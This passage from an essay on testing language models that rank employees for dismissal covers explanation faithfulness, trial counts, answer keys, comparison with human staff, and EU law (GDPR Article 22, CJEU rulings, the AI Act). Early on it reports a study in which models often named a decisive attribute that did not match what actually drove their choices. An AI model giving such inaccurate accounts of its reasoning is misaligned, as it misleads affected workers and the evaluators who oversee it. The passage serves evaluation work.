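If a model's explanation tells B that service decided the case when age did, B may challenge the wrong factor. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested how well such explanations match a model's choices. Four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen 3, compared pairs of medicines, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option in a pair was better on all four. The model chose one option and named an attribute as the most important to its choice.

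Freedman and Toni estimated each model's weights from 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones, with 80.4% accuracy. But the attribute the model named had the most influence according to the weights only 61.0% of the time, ranging from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights, since predictions based on them were wrong for about a fifth of the choices.

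The same comparison would work for A and B. Under the supplier's scheme, A gets 17 more points than B for age and two more for service, while B gets 20 more for family. B therefore scores one point higher overall because of family. A model that applies the scheme but gives B's length of service as the reason fails the test. A model that accurately reports an unlawful reason would pass, so the evaluator should also check whether the law allows the stated criterion.

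### How many trials are enough

If a model breaks a rule in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a violation | Error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is 3/n. One violation in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

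Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues stop testing after 90 passes in a row, which they treat as very strong evidence of a pass rate of at least 95%. A program with exactly that pass rate would pass all 90 trials about 1% of the time. The same standard for a 99% pass rate would require 459 passes in a row.

The trials must be independent. Asking about A and E 300 times in slightly different words is closer to one trial than to 300. Each trial should use a new workforce, drawn at random from the kind of workforce the employer has. A search for difficult cases, like the one Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues programmed, finds more faults, but the formula doesn't apply to its results.

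An error rate of 1% can still be too high. A ranking of ten employees contains 45 pairs, so a 1% error rate per pair gives about a 36% chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent. It is therefore better to count a whole ranking as one trial. The employer also has to repeat the tests regularly because, as Simpson and colleagues found, a model can change while its name stays the same.

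### Who writes the answer key

One careful lawyer with a spreadsheet can write the answer key for a US federal register. Where the statute only lists criteria, lawyers will disagree about some pairs. The evaluator could ask five labour lawyers to judge each pair separately, marking which employee must rank higher or whether either order is lawful. If all five agree on 120 of 200 pairs, the evaluator scores the model on those 120 and treats the rest as open. Scoring against the majority view would be simpler, but when the lawyers split three to two, it would mark the model wrong for agreeing with the two.

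The open pairs still need checking as a group. Each choice may be lawful on its own, but a model that keeps the childless employee in nearly every pair is applying a preference that comes from neither the law nor the employer. If it nearly always keeps a man over a woman, it is probably discriminating by sex.

The choice of lawyers also matters, because those who work for employers may accept a wider range of weights than those who work for unions. German employers and works councils already negotiate point schemes, so they could agree on the key too. Where a statute and a regulation conflict, as they may over US veterans, the key has to state which one it follows. A key can also contain mistakes, as the reference program in Han and colleagues' tax study did, so when a model's answer differs from the key, someone should check both.

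### Comparing models with people

People also rank each other badly. According to Valkanova and Yordanov, earlier experiments found that an irrelevant third candidate influences human recruiters in much the same way as it does GPT-4. It would be strange to reject a model that misreads 2% of personnel files if the staff who now do the job misread 4%. A test would need about 1,100 files for the model and as many for the staff to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

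This argument works for reading files, which a person would usually do otherwise, but not for adding up points, which a spreadsheet would do. The law also forbids managers to discriminate, so evidence that they sometimes do does not excuse discrimination by a model.

We should also demand more of a model than of a manager because a model biased against single parents could harm them in every firm that uses it, rather than in just one. However, an evaluator can find this bias by giving the model thousands of files, which would be hard to do with a manager.

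### European limits on automated decisions

Passing all seven tests wouldn't entitle an employer in the EU to let a model choose whom to dismiss. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a dismissal clearly does. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees can rarely refuse freely. Stricter conditions apply to health data, so a fully automated ranking that counts severe disability would be especially hard to justify.

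*Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsrecht* (Waas 2023), a study of AI in German labour law, treats Article 22 as a ban on automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in December 2023, in the credit-score ruling that affected the Austrian jobseeker case. The ruling concerned a score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having decided anything, while the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

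A manager's signature under a model's ranking may therefore not be enough. The manager needs the time, information and authority to change the ranking. The ruling is in some tension with German employers' freedom to follow the totals from an agreed scheme. But the ruling concerned a predicted probability, so it is uncertain how far it covers a sum of points for age, service and children.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula alone isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets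 must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

With a point scheme, the employer can easily give such an explanation. If the firm keeps two people under the supplier's scheme, it can tell A that two more years of service would have saved their job. If a language model produced the ranking, the employer would have to change A's file and run the ranking again, and the answer would be reliable only if the model had passed the stability test.

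### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists systems intended to make decisions affecting the "termination of work-related contractual relationships". It also lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or revoke them.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The GDPR rules already apply, so the delay doesn't permit employers to automate dismissals in the meantime.

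The Act will require providers to manage risks, keep technical records, and design systems that are appropriately accurate and that people can oversee. Employers will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already finished. A model that only extracts birth dates for a spreadsheet might qualify for that exception, but a model that profiles employees can't, because the Act always treats profiling in Annex III areas as high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines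 on high-risk AI* reports that the employment category covers tools that "affect termination", so a model that ranks people for dismissal would almost certainly fall within it.

The boundary is less clear for benefits. The European Commission says, for example, that a system that only identifies which official should handle an application falls outside the benefits category because it doesn't evaluate the applicant. A system that sets the order in which officials open applications comes closer to evaluating applicants, particularly if delay could leave someone without money for food or rent.

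The Act doesn't prescribe tests like the seven above. A provider can show compliance by following harmonised European standards, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they had published only one standard by the time of the update, on quality management. The others, which are supposed to cover accuracy and robustness, were still in development.
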